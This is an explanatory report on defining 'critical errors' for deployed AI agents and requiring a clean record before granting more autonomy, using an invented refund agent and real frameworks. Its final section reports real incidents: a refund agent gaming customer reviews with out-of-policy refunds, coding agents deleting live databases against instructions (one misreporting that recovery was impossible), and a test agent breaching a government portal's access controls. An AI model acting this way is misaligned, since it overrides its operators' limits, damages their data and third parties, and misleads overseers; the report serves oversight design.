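# Critical errors in deployed AI agents: how they are defined, recorded and used to decide autonomy

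## Autonomy levels and the rule that one critical error blocks promotion

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as paying a refund or changing a customer record. The organisation that runs an agent has to decide which actions it may take and how much of its work a person will check. Several frameworks published in 2026 base this decision on the agent's record, and the organisation relaxes its checks only after a set period without a critical error. A critical error is an outcome that the organisation has named in advance as so serious that one confirmed case blocks promotion, however well the agent performs on average. The term comes from the scoring of calls in contact centres. Promotion means moving the agent to a level with more authority or less review, and demotion means moving it back.

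### How organisations grade an agent's authority

An autonomy level is a defined set of actions an agent may take, together with the human review that applies to them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision rather than something that simply grows as models improve. A very capable agent operates at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on simple, well-scoped work. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to act and depends a good deal on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An organisation can therefore adjust what an agent can do separately from how closely people watch it.

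In May 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published a four-level scale. The last column below adds an illustration to Gartner's descriptions.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read defined data sources and answer the person who asked | Use the answer as they see fit | Finds an order and summarises its history for a clerk |
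| 2. Advise | Draft, recommend and propose, with read-only access | Review every output and carry out the action themselves | Recommends a refund, which the clerk then pays |
| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send messages, change settings | Approve each action before it happens | Prepares the payment and sends it once the clerk agrees |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act independently within set limits | Review exceptions, audit logs and overall results | Pays refunds by itself up to a limit |

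The review that a level requires can be weaker in practice than on paper. Gartner warns that approvals at Level 3 become less reliable when reviewers are rushed or tired, and that even a Level 2 agent can anchor the judgement of the person checking it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five levels, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These don't match Gartner's levels exactly. Gartner's Level 3 requires a person to approve every action, whereas the essay's "approver" is consulted only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on something consequential. The essay's "observer" can only read the logs and press an emergency stop, which is much less than the review Gartner expects at Level 4. In business use, "autonomous" nearly always means autonomous within limits. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review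 of definitions and scales, includes a scale whose top level is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control, but reports, citing work from 2025, that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

An autonomy level can also apply to only part of an agent's work. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) and *Soei* (2026) both propose granting a level for a single skill or class of task. An agent might then pay refunds on its own but still need a clerk's approval to change a delivery address.

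Many companies believe they are already at the upper end of these scales. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval, and 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The managers were describing their own teams, and the five kinds include predictive analytics and other software that few people would call an agent, so the survey is better evidence of what managers believe than of how autonomous their agents are. Among companies that had quickly deployed or scaled AI, a quarter reported losing visibility, control or track of agent permissions.

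Organisations may be becoming more cautious about letting agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reported on two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents either allowed some such changes or were building towards allowing them within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Differences in who responded probably explain part of the 19-point drop, and the question combines current practice with plans.

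Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after something has gone wrong in live use. Its announcement offers no data behind the number, but it is believable that a company would grant an agent authority after a good demonstration and learn what it failed to check only when an incident happens. Requiring a clean record before promotion is meant to reveal those gaps earlier, while people are still checking some of the work.

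### A refund agent up for promotion

In an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 40 refund requests a day. It may pay up to $200 on a verified order, and a person later reviews a random 20% of its refunds, or eight a day. The retailer is considering a promotion that would raise the limit to $500 and end the random sample, so the reviewer would look only at flagged cases. The agent must meet the conditions for promotion throughout a qualifying period of 90 days. If each request counts as one refund, the agent will handle 3,600 refunds in that period, and the reviewer will see about 720 of them.

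On Gartner's scale this agent is at Level 4 both before and after the promotion, so its four levels are too coarse to describe the retailer's decision. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI systems, distinguishes the two stages. In its third tier, people check a sample of finished work, with a suggested starting rate of 20% for teams with no history. In its fourth, they watch the limits, audit periodically and handle exceptions.

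The promotion would let the agent handle more money while fewer people review the results. It would also end the random sample, which is the retailer's only regular check on refunds that nobody questioned. With less review, the retailer would find it harder to notice if the promotion was a mistake.

### Why a good average is not enough

The retailer could use a weighted score to decide, from 90 days of refunds, whether to promote the agent. It would measure several qualities, multiply each by a weight, add the results and promote the agent if the total reached a pass mark. Strengths would then offset weaknesses, which is often desirable because an agent that is a little slow but rarely wrong may well deserve to pass.

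The trouble comes with errors that are rare and grave. Suppose the retailer marks each refund from 0 to 100 and sets the pass mark at an average of 95. The agent scores 99 on 3,599 refunds. On the remaining one it gives a customer's home address to someone impersonating her, and scores 0. The average is

(3,599 × 99 + 1 × 0) / 3,600 = 98.97.

Without the disclosure it would have been 99. The agent could score 0 on 145 refunds, more than one every day, and still pass. A 146th zero would bring the average below 95.

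Adding a separate measure of safety to the score does not fix this, as long as the measure goes into the same sum. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scoring design from Amazon's cloud-computing business with five components: accuracy (25%), safety (20%), consistency (20%), compliance (20%) and efficiency (15%). Take an agent with a safety score of 0 and full marks on everything else:

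0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 80.

AWS's "Trusted" tier, where an agent may execute and modify things, covers scores from 71 to 90. An agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80, enough for promotion to that tier even with the five-point margin AWS requires. This case is extreme, since an agent that unsafe would hardly get full marks for compliance, but it shows that a 20% weight on safety can fail to block an unsafe agent. AWS evidently saw the problem, because it also sets a separate minimum safety score. An agent that falls below the minimum moves down at once, whatever its total.

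A minimum safety score is still a weaker condition than zero critical errors, because the score summarizes many actions and an agent can lose some points and stay above the minimum. AWS also computes its scores over a rolling window of 50 actions. At 40 refunds a day, even counting only one action per refund, an error would drop out of the window after little more than a day. A window that short suits a system meant to react quickly to a deteriorating agent, but it suits a 90-day promotion decision much less well unless someone keeps a separate record of what happened.

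Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and leave safety out of their overall score altogether. They tested 15 models and averaged three qualities: consistency, robustness and predictability. Their reason for reporting safety separately is that an agent can behave well 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and an average would bury the 1%. Their safety score is

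safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with severity set at 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Applied to the refund agent, a single high-severity violation in 3,600 refunds gives 1 − (1/3,600 × 1), or about 0.9997. Four low-severity violations give 1 − (4/3,600 × 0.25), which is the same number. So even a score devoted entirely to safety lets frequency and gravity trade against each other, and a retailer looking at 0.9997 could not tell a disclosed home address from four trivial slips. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly treat any deterioration in their safety measures as a hard constraint, to be looked at on its own.

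One of their two benchmarks simulates airline customer service, with agents that change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. High-severity violations were rare, and the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The evidence is thin in places, since this part of the study used 26 tasks and relied on an AI model to judge violations. Still, an average is least suited to results like these, where a few serious errors occur among many minor ones.

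The alternative is a separate condition that the agent must meet however well it performs elsewhere. The British driving test works this way. According to the official guidance, *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate can make up to 15 driving faults and still pass, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure. A retailer could similarly require both an average of 95 and none of the errors it cares about most.

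A stand-alone condition ignores how many grave errors an agent made. An agent with one grave error in 3,600 refunds and an agent with 30 both fail, though the retailer would surely want to treat them differently. Averaging is probably better for losses that money can repair. If the agent overpays a customer by $15, the savings on thousands of correct refunds make up for it, but they don't help a customer whose address went to a stranger. A stand-alone condition is justified only to the extent that no amount of good work compensates for the error. An organisation that applies one to ordinary mistakes will block useful agents for little gain.

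### The zero requirement

The organisation promotes an agent only if its record for the qualifying period contains no critical errors. This zero requirement is the stand-alone condition applied to promotion.

Two frameworks from 2026 state almost exactly this rule. Bara's, from February, allows promotion only if there were "no critical errors in the evaluation period". It also sets conditions on the ordinary error rate, the time served and the resources for review at the next tier. In September the market-research firm IDC published *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), which requires an AI system to meet all six conditions at once. One is "zero critical override events", meaning that no person had to correct an outcome of high or critical severity. IDC counts corrections rather than errors, so a grave error that nobody noticed, or that somebody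 noticed too late to correct, does not count.

Neither version has been tested much. Bara lists field studies as future work and describes the framework's thresholds as reasoned estimates. IDC draws on its research into AI for compliance and supplier risk, but reports no results from an organisation that applied the six conditions.

Not every framework includes the requirement. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a proposed design for agents that repair computer networks, promotes an agent if it consistently meets thresholds on four measures: success rate, time to resolution, the share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, and how often changes have to be undone. Requiring the agent to meet every threshold is better than using a weighted score, because speed cannot make up for frequent errors. But each measure is still a rate or an average. One disastrous action in 3,600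 is an error rate of 0.03%, and few companies would set a threshold low enough to catch it.

How much that matters depends on what checks the agent's decision before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. At Gartner's Level 3, an attentive clerk stops the bad refund before the money is sent. The retailer's agent is already past that level, and the promotion would remove most of the remaining checks. Requiring zero critical errors makes most sense for promotions like this one. However, Bara's framework never defines "critical error", so a retailer that adopted the rule would first have to write down which outcomes count as one.

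## Deciding in advance which outcomes are critical

Contact centres drew up lists of critical errors for their human staff before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. COPC, a consulting company that writes performance standards for the industry, usually splits accuracy into three measures, one for each class of critical error (*Contact Center Glossary*). A customer-critical error substantially damages the customer's experience. The examples in COPC's *Customer Critical Error* include wrong information, broken promises, long waits, rudeness and lack of empathy. A business-critical error causes the company unnecessary cost or lost revenue (*Business Critical Error*). A compliance-critical error breaks a law, a regulation or a company policy. The examples in *Compliance Critical Error* include privacy violations, false statements about prices or terms, and skipped disclaimers.

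A retailer could use these classes to look for outcomes that might be critical, since they cover harm to the customer, the company and its legal position. It is a business-critical error if the refund agent overpays someone, and a compliance-critical one if it gives out a home address. The classes overlap, so a wrong statement about the returns policy could fall under both customer and compliance.

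COPC's classes are much too broad for a zero requirement, though. COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022) reports average accuracy of 86% to 98%, depending on the class, in the company's certification programmes. Even in the best class, about 2% of monitored transactions contained a critical error. At that rate, the retailer would expect about 14 critical errors in the 720 refunds its reviewer sees in 90 days, and it would almost never promote an agent that was as good as a typical contact centre. The classes are suited to tracking and reducing an error rate, but a zero requirement needs a shorter list of more serious errors.

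The auto-fail, a harsher device used in contact centres, comes closer. Kaizo's *Auto-Fail Criteria in QA*, a guide from a vendor of quality-assurance software, describes it as a criterion that sets the whole evaluation of a conversation to zero when the agent breaches it. In Amazon's contact-centre product, according to AWS's *How point-based scoring is calculated in Connect Customer*, the score is the points earned divided by the maximum points, times 100. When a reviewer picks an answer marked as an automatic fail, the software sets the earned points to zero, either for one section of the form or for all of it, and leaves the maximum unchanged. Suppose an agent does everything perfectly on a 120-point form except for one automatic fail in a 20-point section. If the fail covers only that section, good work elsewhere still earns the agent 100/120, or 83%. If it covers the whole form, the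 agent scores 0, and good work elsewhere can't make up for the error.

Vendors now offer the same setting for AI agents. According to *Evaluation Forms*, the documentation for Kore.ai's quality software, a manager can mark a question as a "Fatal Error" on forms for AI agents as well as on forms for people.

An auto-fail sets the score of only one conversation to zero, however, so a retailer that averaged hundreds of evaluations would hide that zero again. Kaizo therefore recommends reporting the number of auto-fails on a separate line. A retailer that requires zero auto-fails would use that number.

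### Tests for putting an outcome on the list

Kaizo, a vendor, recommends treating a breach as an auto-fail only if it meets five conditions: it either happened or didn't, with no partial cases; a reviewer can point to it in the transcript; two reviewers would always agree on whether it occurred; a single breach has severe consequences; and the agent could have avoided it. These conditions are meant for scoring conversations, so they need some adjustment for an agent that also pays out money, where the payment log matters as much as the transcript.

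Nearly everything on a scorecard is important to somebody, so Kaizo tests for severity by having managers write down the specific consequence of one breach. If they can't describe a consequence too serious for an ordinary deduction, the item returns to the weighted criteria. For example, disclosing a home address passes this test, but a $15 overpayment does not.

Reversibility is the next consideration. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report with contributors from universities, companies and civil society groups, uses it as one of three factors for deciding how closely to monitor an agent in real time. The factors are:

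- **Stakes**, or how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Access to sensitive personal or financial data makes the stakes high, and so do communications that can create legal liability. Scheduling and summarising are low-stakes.
- **Reversibility**, or how easily someone can correct or undo a failure. The report classes financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
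- **Affordances**, or what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools, or remembers things from one session to the next, has more of them than an agent that follows a fixed workflow.

The report is meant to guide monitoring, but its factors can also help the retailer list critical errors, provided it doesn't apply them mechanically. Every refund is a financial transaction, so if irreversibility were enough, every wrong refund would be a critical error, including the $15 overpayment. The retailer may never get the $15 back, but it can absorb the loss, whereas it can't make a stranger forget an address. A better test is whether anyone can repair the damage, which may be possible even when no one can reverse the transaction.

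An agent's affordances determine which grave outcomes are possible, so the retailer should consider the worst thing the agent could do with each of its tools. If the refund agent can look up orders, send messages and pay refunds but can't delete records, the list needs no entry for deletion. If the developers later give it a memory that lasts between sessions, it could carry one customer's details into another customer's conversation, and the entry on disclosure would have to cover that. Partnership on AI also warns that failures tend to become subtler, or to cascade, as affordances grow. The retailer therefore has good reason to revisit the list when the agent gets a new tool.

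Kaizo thinks the requirement that two reviewers agree eliminates the most candidates for the auto-fail list. Rudeness can be serious, but reviewers reading the same transcript disagree about what counts as rude, so Kaizo would weight it heavily and keep it off the list. Several of COPC's customer-critical examples, such as lack of empathy, would be treated the same way.

Kaizo's standard is that reviewers must *always* agree, which is probably unattainable. England's health service has kept a national list of "Never Events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, since 2009. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* sets out the definitions, with exclusions for particular procedures. Staff reported 416 incidents as Never Events for the year to March 2026, of which 403 appeared to meet the definition in NHS England's provisional count. The other 13, about 3%, did not clearly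 qualify, even after years of national work on the wording. A retailer can at least find its worst ambiguities with little effort by giving two reviewers the draft entries and 50 past refunds, including some awkward ones, and rewriting any entry on which they differ. Reviewers also become less consistent with each other over time, and version 7.0 of COPC's standard required centres to check them against a common reference at least every quarter.

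The last test is whether the agent could have avoided the error. The Never Events list shows the risk of making this test too strict. The English definition requires that an incident be "wholly preventable" because strong national safeguards exist that every provider should have in place, such as a connector that physically cannot fit the wrong tube. Reviewers later found that some listed events had no safeguard that strong. NHS England took the removal of the wrong tooth off the list because patients have different numbers of teeth in different places and the existing checks could not prevent every mistake. In a 2024 consultation reported in NHS England's *Never Events framework*, 66% of the 854 respondents called the framework unfit for purpose and 8% thought it effective. The preferred option was a new system in which an event need not be wholly preventable to count.

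The equivalent American list has a looser test. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) sets out 28 "serious reportable events" in health care, which more than 30 states use in some form. An event must be "largely preventable", meaning a provider could likely have avoided it by following generally accepted standards of care. A similar test would work for an agent, counting an error only if the agent could likely have avoided it with the information and tools it had.

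Kaizo uses the test mostly to be fair to staff, who stop trusting the scorecard if they get a zero for a system outage. That reason hardly applies to the retailer's refund agent, which is software. Suppose the identity-checking service wrongly reports that a caller has passed, and the agent then reads out the address on the account. The agent followed its instructions, but the same thing would happen after promotion, with fewer people checking. The retailer can reasonably leave this case off the agent's own record, because it is little evidence of how well the agent works. But the retailer should repair the service before promoting the agent.

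### Counting harm or counting crossed boundaries

Once an outcome has passed these tests, the retailer has to decide when it counts as a critical error. The retailer can define the error by harm, so that it counts only if a customer or the retailer suffers a stated kind of loss. Or it can define the error by a boundary, a written limit on what the agent may do, disclose, spend or promise. The error then counts whenever the agent exceeds that limit, even if no one is harmed.

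A definition based on harm reflects what the retailer cares about and covers mistakes that nobody foresaw when writing the limits. Suppose a group of fraudsters finds that the agent accepts a certain kind of photograph as proof of damage, and collects 50 refunds of $180 each. The retailer loses $9,000, but if it counts only crossed boundaries, it records no critical errors, because every payment went to a verified order and stayed below the $200 limit.

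Waiting for harm is a problem because harm depends on luck. If two agents each give an address to an impersonator, one impersonator might lose interest while the other turns up at the house, but the agents behaved identically and are equally unfit for promotion. If one disclosure in ten led to harm that the retailer heard about, an agent that made three disclosures in 90 days would have a 73% chance of a clean record (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73). Harm can also emerge late. The National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) tells hospitals to report an event no matter how late they learn of it, because the extent of the harm may not be apparent during treatment. Similarly, a retailer might learn on day 120 about harm from a disclosure on day 40, too late to inform its decision to promote the agent on day 90.

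A crossed boundary is easier to spot and agree on, and nobody has to wait for the consequences. A single crossing can also be evidence of weak controls. NHS England's *Never Events* treats even one never event as a red flag that a provider's systems for following safety advice may not be robust. The same reasoning applies to an agent that ignores a spending limit, because the retailer is about to rely on that limit much more heavily.

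A drawback of setting limits in advance is that some breaches are trivial. If the limit is $200, an agent that refunds $201 for a return worth $201 has broken it without hurting anyone. Blocking the agent's promotion for that would be hard to defend, and people would soon stop taking the list seriously. England's list of Never Events has a similar problem. NHS England notes that people often think these are the worst incidents in medicine, although many cause no serious long-term harm, and that this misunderstanding encourages blame.

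The American list combines the two approaches. Of its 28 events, 19 have "patient harm" in their names and count only if the harm was serious, meaning death, or harm that requires major intervention such as surgery, or that impairs the patient's ability to carry out daily activities. The other nine count "regardless of the outcome". For example, releasing a patient who lacks the capacity to make decisions to an unauthorised person always counts, but if such a patient wanders off alone, the event counts only if serious harm follows. Falls and medication errors also count only if they cause serious harm, presumably because they are so common that counting every one would obscure the other events. The National Quality Forum says it includes the nine events that count regardless of outcome because any occurrence points to a weakness that could lead to serious harm and that can be prevented by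 following accepted standards.

The retailer could divide its own list in a similar way. Where it can write a clear rule, and breaking that rule is nearly always a bad sign, it should count any breach as critical. Examples are disclosing personal data and paying the wrong account. Where the agent uses judgement within its authority, such as deciding whether a photograph proves damage, no useful rule exists and the retailer has to set a threshold of harm. A list that combines both kinds of entry is longer and needs more explanation, but a list with only one kind has a large and predictable gap.

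### Near misses

A near miss is an attempted action that would have been a critical error if a control or a person had not stopped it. Hospitals that follow the American list count near misses for the nine events that apply regardless of outcome. The National Quality Forum says staff should report these events even if someone caught the problem before it reached the patient.

There is a good argument for treating an agent's near misses the same way. An agent that is stopped from sending money to a stranger is no more trustworthy than one that succeeds. However, organisations install controls because agents make mistakes. Partnership on AI recommends layers of controls before, during and across an agent's actions, arguing that no single control will catch everything. If every blocked attempt ruled out promotion, controls that caught more mistakes would also prevent more promotions. Staff might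 also become reluctant to report attempts that did no damage.

A workable compromise is to judge a near miss by whether it would still be stopped after the promotion. The refund agent's limit is to rise from $200 to $500. Suppose it tries to pay $450 on an order it has not verified, and the payment system refuses because of the $200 limit. Nothing would stop that payment after promotion, so the near miss should block promotion just as a completed payment would. The system would refuse a $900 payment both before and after promotion, so the retailer can log and investigate such an attempt without treating it as a critical error, though it should still worry if these attempts keep happening. IDC's condition counts the times a person had to correct a grave outcome, so it includes some near misses but not those that software stopped.

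### Small errors that add up

The opposite difficulty is an error too small to be critical that happens repeatedly. The 2026 edition of COPC's standard, Release 8.0, applies the same rules to people and to AI systems, and COPC's *Key Updates at a glance* says that those making frequent errors "must be disabled from transactions until issues are addressed". A separate rule about frequency, like this one, is the right way to handle most small errors. If the agent makes unrelated slips on 2% of its refunds, costing $15 each, the retailer loses $1,080 over 90 days, and the ordinary error rate is enough to capture the problem.

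A single fault can cause a large loss by repeating, and software is especially prone to this. An agent that misunderstands a rule about delivery charges could apply the mistake to every refund it handles, whereas a clerk with the same misunderstanding affects only her own customers and may well be corrected by a colleague. If the agent overpaid by $15 on each of 3,600 refunds, the retailer would lose $54,000 without one payment that looked alarming. It makes sense to treat this as one large error rather than thousands of small ones, which the retailer can do by limiting the total loss allowed from a single cause. The agent would cross a $5,000 limit on its 334th overpayment, in its ninth day of work.

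Somebody has to decide whether two overpayments had "a single cause", and reviewers won't always agree. The retailer might group errors by the policy rule the agent misapplied, which is cruder than a real diagnosis but much easier to repeat. Kaizo makes a related distinction for human staff. It treats one auto-fail from a strong agent as an incident, three on the same criterion as a pattern, and the same failure across many agents as a sign of a fault in the process or the training.

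### Who approves the list, and when it may change

The list's approvers should include people who would have to deal with the consequences. For the refund agent, these might be the retailer's data-protection officer, finance manager and head of customer service. The team that runs the agent should help draft the list because it knows best what the agent can do, but it shouldn't have the final word because it usually wants the agent promoted. The approvers should sign a dated version before the qualifying period starts. Software such as Kore.ai's *Evaluation Forms*, which has a version history and an audit trail, can help with this.

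The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum used a much longer process to choose their 28 events. Three expert panels reviewed more than 70 candidates, and the public commented in three rounds, before a vote settled the final list. A retailer doesn't need all of that for a refund agent, but it is still worth starting with many more candidates than the list will hold, because rejecting some forces the writers to say what makes the others worse.

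Lists also grow, and Kaizo describes how this usually happens. After an incident, someone asks why quality control missed it, and a new auto-fail goes on the scorecard. Nobody removes one, because that would suggest the problem doesn't matter. Once scores of zero become common, managers explain them away instead of investigating. Kaizo suggests keeping to five auto-fails or fewer, a number it offers as an opinion and not a benchmark, and holding a scheduled review in which every item must be justified again. It also advises running a new criterion in observation mode first, so that the software logs each breach without changing any score. The retailer could do the same with a new entry, to learn how often it is triggered before letting it block a promotion.

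The retailer should not change the list during a qualifying period. The clearest abuse would be to remove or narrow an entry after the agent has breached it. The agent would then have no critical errors only because the retailer redefined the term after seeing the result. The managers may sincerely believe that the entry was badly drafted, and may even be right, but they reached that view knowing how the change would affect the agent's record. They should let the error stand, correct the entry, and start a new qualifying period.

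Adding an entry also causes a problem, because earlier refunds were not checked for that error. If the retailer adds one on day 60, then by day 90 the reviewer has watched for that error for only 30 days and seen about 240 of the 1,200 refunds the agent handled in that time. A statement that the agent had "no critical errors in 90 days" would be wrong for that entry. The retailer could send reviewers back through the first 60 days if its logs hold enough detail, or start a new 90 days for the new entry alone. If the danger is urgent, it should restrict the agent at once, regardless of the list.

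A change of definition can also alter a count when practice has not changed. When NHS England excluded wrong-tooth removal from 1 April 2021, a dental hospital's number of Never Events could have fallen that day even if its dentists kept removing as many wrong teeth as before. Small changes of wording may also affect the count. *The never ending story of never events in the NHS*, from the *British Journal of Nursing*, notes that the official definition required incidents to be "wholly" preventable in 2018, while later guidance said "largely". The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum report that states and health systems have adopted their list with modified definitions, which makes it hard to follow trends nationally or over time.

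Standards bodies deal with this by publishing a revision before they apply it. COPC, for example, has released its new standard but will certify existing clients against it only from January 2027. The retailer would naturally apply a revised list from the first day of the next qualifying period.

### A model list for the refund agent

The entries below apply these choices to the invented retailer. Their layout is based on the guidance for the American hospital list, which gives each event a name, an intent, key definitions and points to consider when reporting. The limits and dollar amounts are illustrative, and nobody has tested these entries in use.

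| Critical error | Boundary | Observable outcome | Exclusions | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosing personal data | The agent gives a customer's address, contact details, payment details or order history only to someone who has passed the identity check for that account | The agent sends any of this data to a person who has not passed | The person passed the check with stolen details and the agent followed the procedure; another system sent the data | An unverified caller guesses a street name and the agent confirms it. **Counts**, because the caller now knows the guess was right |
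| 2. Paying the wrong account | Refunds go to the payment method used for the order, unless a clerk approves another | Money reaches any other account, whatever the amount | The bank redirects a payment from a closed card; the order record was already wrong | The buyer asks for store credit and the agent adds it to the buyer's own account. **Does not count**, because the buyer keeps the value and the retailer can reverse it |
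| 3. Evading the payment limit | The agent pays at most $200 per return request, and only on a verified order | The agent pays on an unverified order, or pays more than $200 on one request in one or several payments, without a clerk's approval | The excess is under $5 and comes from tax, rounding or currency conversion | A customer returns two $120 items a week apart and the agent refunds both. **Does not count**, because there were two requests. Splitting one $240 request in two would count |
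| 4. Making an unauthorised promise | The agent promises only what the written returns policy allows | A message commits the retailer to paying more than $200 that the policy does not allow | The agent correctly quoted a policy page that was out of date; a clerk approved the promise | The agent says a $300 refund "should arrive by Friday" and it arrives on Monday. **Does not count**, because the customer was entitled to the money |
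| 5. Causing a large loss within its authority | Wrong payments that break the same policy rule total no more than $5,000 in a qualifying period | The total passes $5,000, even if every payment was under $200 | The written rule was itself wrong; the agent had no means of detecting false data from another system | Overpaid delivery charges cost $4,000 and duplicate refunds $1,500. **Does not count**, because two rules were involved, though both sums enter the ordinary error rate |

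A near miss under any of the first four entries counts when the promotion would remove or relax the control that stopped it.

The first four entries are defined by boundaries and the fifth by harm. Disclosure most clearly belongs on the list, because no amount of good work makes up for it. The third entry is included even though a $210 refund does little financial harm, because the retailer is about to raise the limit and stop its random checks, and an agent that gets around a $200 limit will probably get around a $500 one. The small tolerance for tax and rounding excludes harmless cases such as a $201 refund. For the fourth entry, Kaizo would make any promise of a refund outside the policy an auto-fail, because the business then has to honour it. The $200 threshold narrows that rule, since a mistaken offer of a $10 voucher is a poor reason to restart a 90-day period.

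The fifth entry is the most debatable. Money can repair the loss, so under a strict reading of the severity test the error should be counted only in the ordinary error rate, and a larger company might well do that. A small retailer may find a $5,000 loss harder to absorb. The promotion also makes the error more expensive, because each wrong payment could reach $500, and harder to discover, because the random sample will be gone. Customers rarely complain about being overpaid, and a reviewer who checks refunds one at a time could approve every one of them, so the retailer will need someone to add up the losses across many refunds.

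## Testing the definition on real failures and legal reporting rules

The refund agent is imaginary, so real failures are a better test of the choices behind its list. Enough is known about five real failures to classify them, though some accounts are much more detailed than others. For this comparison, a harm definition counts any lasting injury to a person and any loss above $5,000, the figure in the retailer's fifth entry, while a boundary definition counts any breach of a limit.

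### Losses that built up quietly

In early 2026 CNBC reported two failures in which a system repeated one mistake many times, and the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV relayed both. In one, IBM found a customer-service agent approving refunds outside the policy. The agent was allowed to approve refunds within the policy, but it received positive reviews for some improper ones and began to optimise for reviews. The account gives no amounts or dates and doesn't explain how IBM noticed.

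This failure counts as critical from the first improper refund under a boundary definition, but only once the losses pass $5,000 under a harm definition. The retailer's own list works like the harm definition here, because an improper refund of $80, paid to the right account on a verified order, breaks none of the first four entries. If one request in ten led to such a refund, the agent would make four a day, and the total would pass $5,000 with the 63rd refund, on the 16th day.

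That delay is defensible financially, because the ordinary error rate would already be 10%, but it is harder to justify as a judgement of the agent, which has stopped applying the policy whenever a good review is on offer. A retailer worried about this could lower the limit for the fifth entry, and could also withhold customer reviews from the agent.

The other failure, described by John Bruggeman, head of information security at the technology firm CBTS, happened at a drinks maker whose system could trigger production orders. When the company introduced holiday labels, the system did not recognise them, treated them as a sign of an error, and kept ordering more production, leaving hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. Bruggeman's account, as relayed, leaves out who discovered the problem and how long that took.

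A harm definition would almost certainly count this failure, since 200,000 cans would cost $10,000 even at five cents each. A boundary definition probably would not, because the system seems to have had authority to place each order. It would count the failure only if the company had also limited the total, for example by requiring a person to approve production above a weekly maximum. Such a limit is worth setting because the system would reach it before most of the cans were made.

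### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could change code and access the live database, but Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted the database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent and described it publicly within days. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

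Under a boundary definition this is a critical error, because the agent destroyed live data during a freeze. Under a harm definition it probably isn't, because the data was recovered and Lemkin lost mostly time. One could object that the freeze was only an instruction typed into a conversation, with no control enforcing it. An organisation can avoid that argument by adding a standing entry to its list, such as "the agent deletes no live data without a person's approval".

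A similar case from April 2026 ended worse. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. When the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, it deleted the company's production database and backups. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still trying to restore service for his customers.

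Both agents deleted live data that nobody had asked them to delete. A definition based on harm would probably block only the PocketOS agent's promotion, because Crane had lost his backups while Lemkin could restore his data. That difference was largely luck, as it was with the two disclosed addresses.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has by far the best timeline, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes them. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

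The harm seems to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI describes the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and says its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Both assessments came early, and one is from the company responsible, but the documents tabled later don't contradict them.

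OpenAI's security team found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between August and September to the need to validate and investigate the facts. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to establish why. The 83 days between the breach and the first notice took up nearly all of a 90-day qualifying period.

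This incident would not count under a harm definition, and it would count under a boundary definition only if OpenAI had written down the relevant limit. Albanese said the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no", and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The agent therefore crossed a limit set by another organisation. Any organisation whose agent can browse the web needs an entry for this in its list, such as "the agent does not get past another organisation's access controls". The refund agent's list has no such entry because that agent can't browse.

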